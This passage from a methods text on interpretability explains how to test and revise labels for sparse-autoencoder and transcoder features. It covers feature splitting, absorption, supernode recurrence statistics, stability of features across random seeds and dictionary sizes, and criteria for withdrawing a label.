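Training encourages splitting because it penalises the number of active features. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active features for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, is sparser because it needs only one, but it has no feature that is active on everything blue. Similarly, a large transcoder may have features for "during"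 in several kinds of context and none for the word in general.

Absorption is a related problem, in which a general feature stays inactive in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature covers them instead. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a feature for words starting with L alongside one for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but if the "lion" feature also writes the information that the word starts with L, the general feature can stay inactive, and the dictionary needs one fewer active feature.

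After splitting, each feature needs a narrower label, whereas after absorption the general label is still right apart from some exceptions, which should be concentrated on particular words. One can check this by finding which other features are active on "lion" and testing whether one of them has the effect that the general feature should have had.

An annotator shouldn't assume absorption without such a check, because absorption could be used to explain away almost any missed prompt. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw neither splitting nor absorption in their own transcoders under normal training. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs on MLP layers either, although they warn that the usual measure may not suit those SAEs.

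### When a group recurs but its members change

If several features share a concept, the natural repair is to label the group, called a supernode, instead of each feature. "This group promotes 'during'" may be true even if no single feature in it fits that label. But Ameisen and colleagues say that grouping features by hand probably loses information. It also makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different features in the group may be active on different prompts.

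A group can recur because it is large. Suppose each of ten features is active on 30% of prompts, independently of the others and of the concept. The chance that at least one is active on a given prompt is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the chance that this happens on all twelve "during" prompts is about 71%. Any one feature has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being active on all twelve. A group's recurrence is therefore evidence only if the group recurs more regularly than random groups of the same size and similar activity.

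Interventions also provide weaker evidence when a group's members change between prompts. If features 1 and 2 are active on one prompt and features 3 and 4 on another, successful interventions on both prompts don't replicate each other, because they test different features. Neither result shows that intervening on features 1 and 2 would work on the second prompt. In the worst case, the annotator picks the members after seeing each graph, so the group is almost certain to appear.

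To avoid this, the annotator can choose the members using half of the prompts and keep the list fixed for the rest. If the concept needs new members on new prompts, the annotator should write a rule for admitting them before looking at the graphs. For "during", the rule could be to admit a feature if "during" is among the ten tokens its weights promote most. Reporting which members were active on each prompt lets readers see whether the group is a stable set or a loose collection.

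A group of features can have a stable effect even when its members change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selects a circuit of SAE features by comparing examples with and without a behaviour, then averages the features' decoder vectors to steer Gemma-2 2B. Redrawing the examples from the same pool changed which features were selected, but changed the average vector much less.

| Agreement between two draws | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
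|---|---|---|
| Overlap in features (Jaccard) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Overlap in edges (Jaccard) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of steering vectors (cosine) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The reduction in each behaviour was also nearly the same for both draws. The features changed more for sycophancy than for toxicity, but the average vector changed less. An average doesn't show which features contributed, so these results support a label for the group's combined effect but provide little evidence about any particular member. They also come from only two draws.

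### Would the label survive another dictionary?

A repaired label may still depend on the dictionary that the feature came from, because training from different random starting weights produces different features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

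Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with an older kind of sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of features active on each token.

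A feature with an accurate label won't necessarily reappear in another SAE. One feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model using this description to recognise passages that activate the feature scored 0.865 out of 1. But the feature's closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a quite different description. On average, though, features shared by more of the SAEs were easier to describe.

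Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on the same layer of GPT-2 small. In the larger SAE, 657 features had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature that responds to "make sure". The other 879 had a match. Since the smaller SAE has only 768 features, some of its features must match more than one in the larger SAE, as one would expect from feature splitting.

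Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a large one, to see whether the large SAE's features break down into simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. "Einstein" can be a correct label for a feature in the large SAE even if a smaller SAE represents him only by several features together. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size is right and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

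Findings on how feature overlap varies by layer don't agree well enough to provide a rule. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that in the early layers of a model trained on molecules, larger dictionaries contained close copies of over 80% of a smaller dictionary's features. Exact matches were less reliable in deeper layers. Paulo and Belrose, who changed the random seed rather than the dictionary size, found less overlap in the earliest layers and the last layer than in the middle ones.

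Attribution graphs usually rely on transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the seed test on transcoders at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. About 9,800 of 32,000 features reappeared with a new seed, but only 22,000 of a million did in a larger transcoder. Most of the smaller transcoder's stable features closely match single neurons in the original model. The paper's counts imply that about 94% of that transcoder's neuron-like features reappeared, compared with about 9% of its other features.

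In the last third of the model, neuron-like features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. A late-layer feature from such a graph is therefore more likely to be stable than one picked at random. Neuron-like features are much less common in early layers. An annotator can check whether a feature is neuron-like by comparing its vectors with the model's neurons.

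The 9% figure may exaggerate how much the other features differ. In some of the transcoders, these features kept part of the random direction they started with, so two of them could respond to the same text and still fail a test based on the similarity of their vectors. The features' activity on the same prompts is also worth comparing.

Whether any of this counts against a label depends on the claim. "This feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" is about one feature in one dictionary, and it can be true even if no other dictionary has such a feature. The claim that the model itself has a distinct component for these sums needs more support. A researcher can test it by looking for a counterpart in a dictionary trained with another seed and checking the same predictions on new prompts. If several features in that dictionary together play the same role,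 the claim should be about the group. If the researcher finds no counterpart, the label should name the dictionary it applies to.

### Withdrawing the label

Some features should lose their labels altogether. If removing a feature has no more effect than removing matched controls, and near-miss prompts activate it as often as target prompts do, there is no support for what the label says about either the feature's effect or when it activates. A label should also be dropped if it needs a new exception after every test, because it eventually becomes only a list of the results so far.

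Limiting the number of revisions in advance helps keep a wrong label from passing by chance. If each round of fresh prompts has a 5% chance of passing a wrong label, an annotator who tries five wrong labels in turn has about a 23% chance that at least one will pass. The annotator should therefore report the number of earlier attempts with the final label, and apply a stricter test after several failures.

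Withdrawing a label doesn't invalidate the graphs that contain the feature. The method computes edges and influence scores without using labels, so the feature can stay as an unlabelled node. But the annotator should recheck any supernode that included the feature because of its label, and any neighbour whose label relied on the withdrawn one. A record of rejected labels and the prompts on which they failed would keep the next annotator from reading the same passages and proposing the same label.
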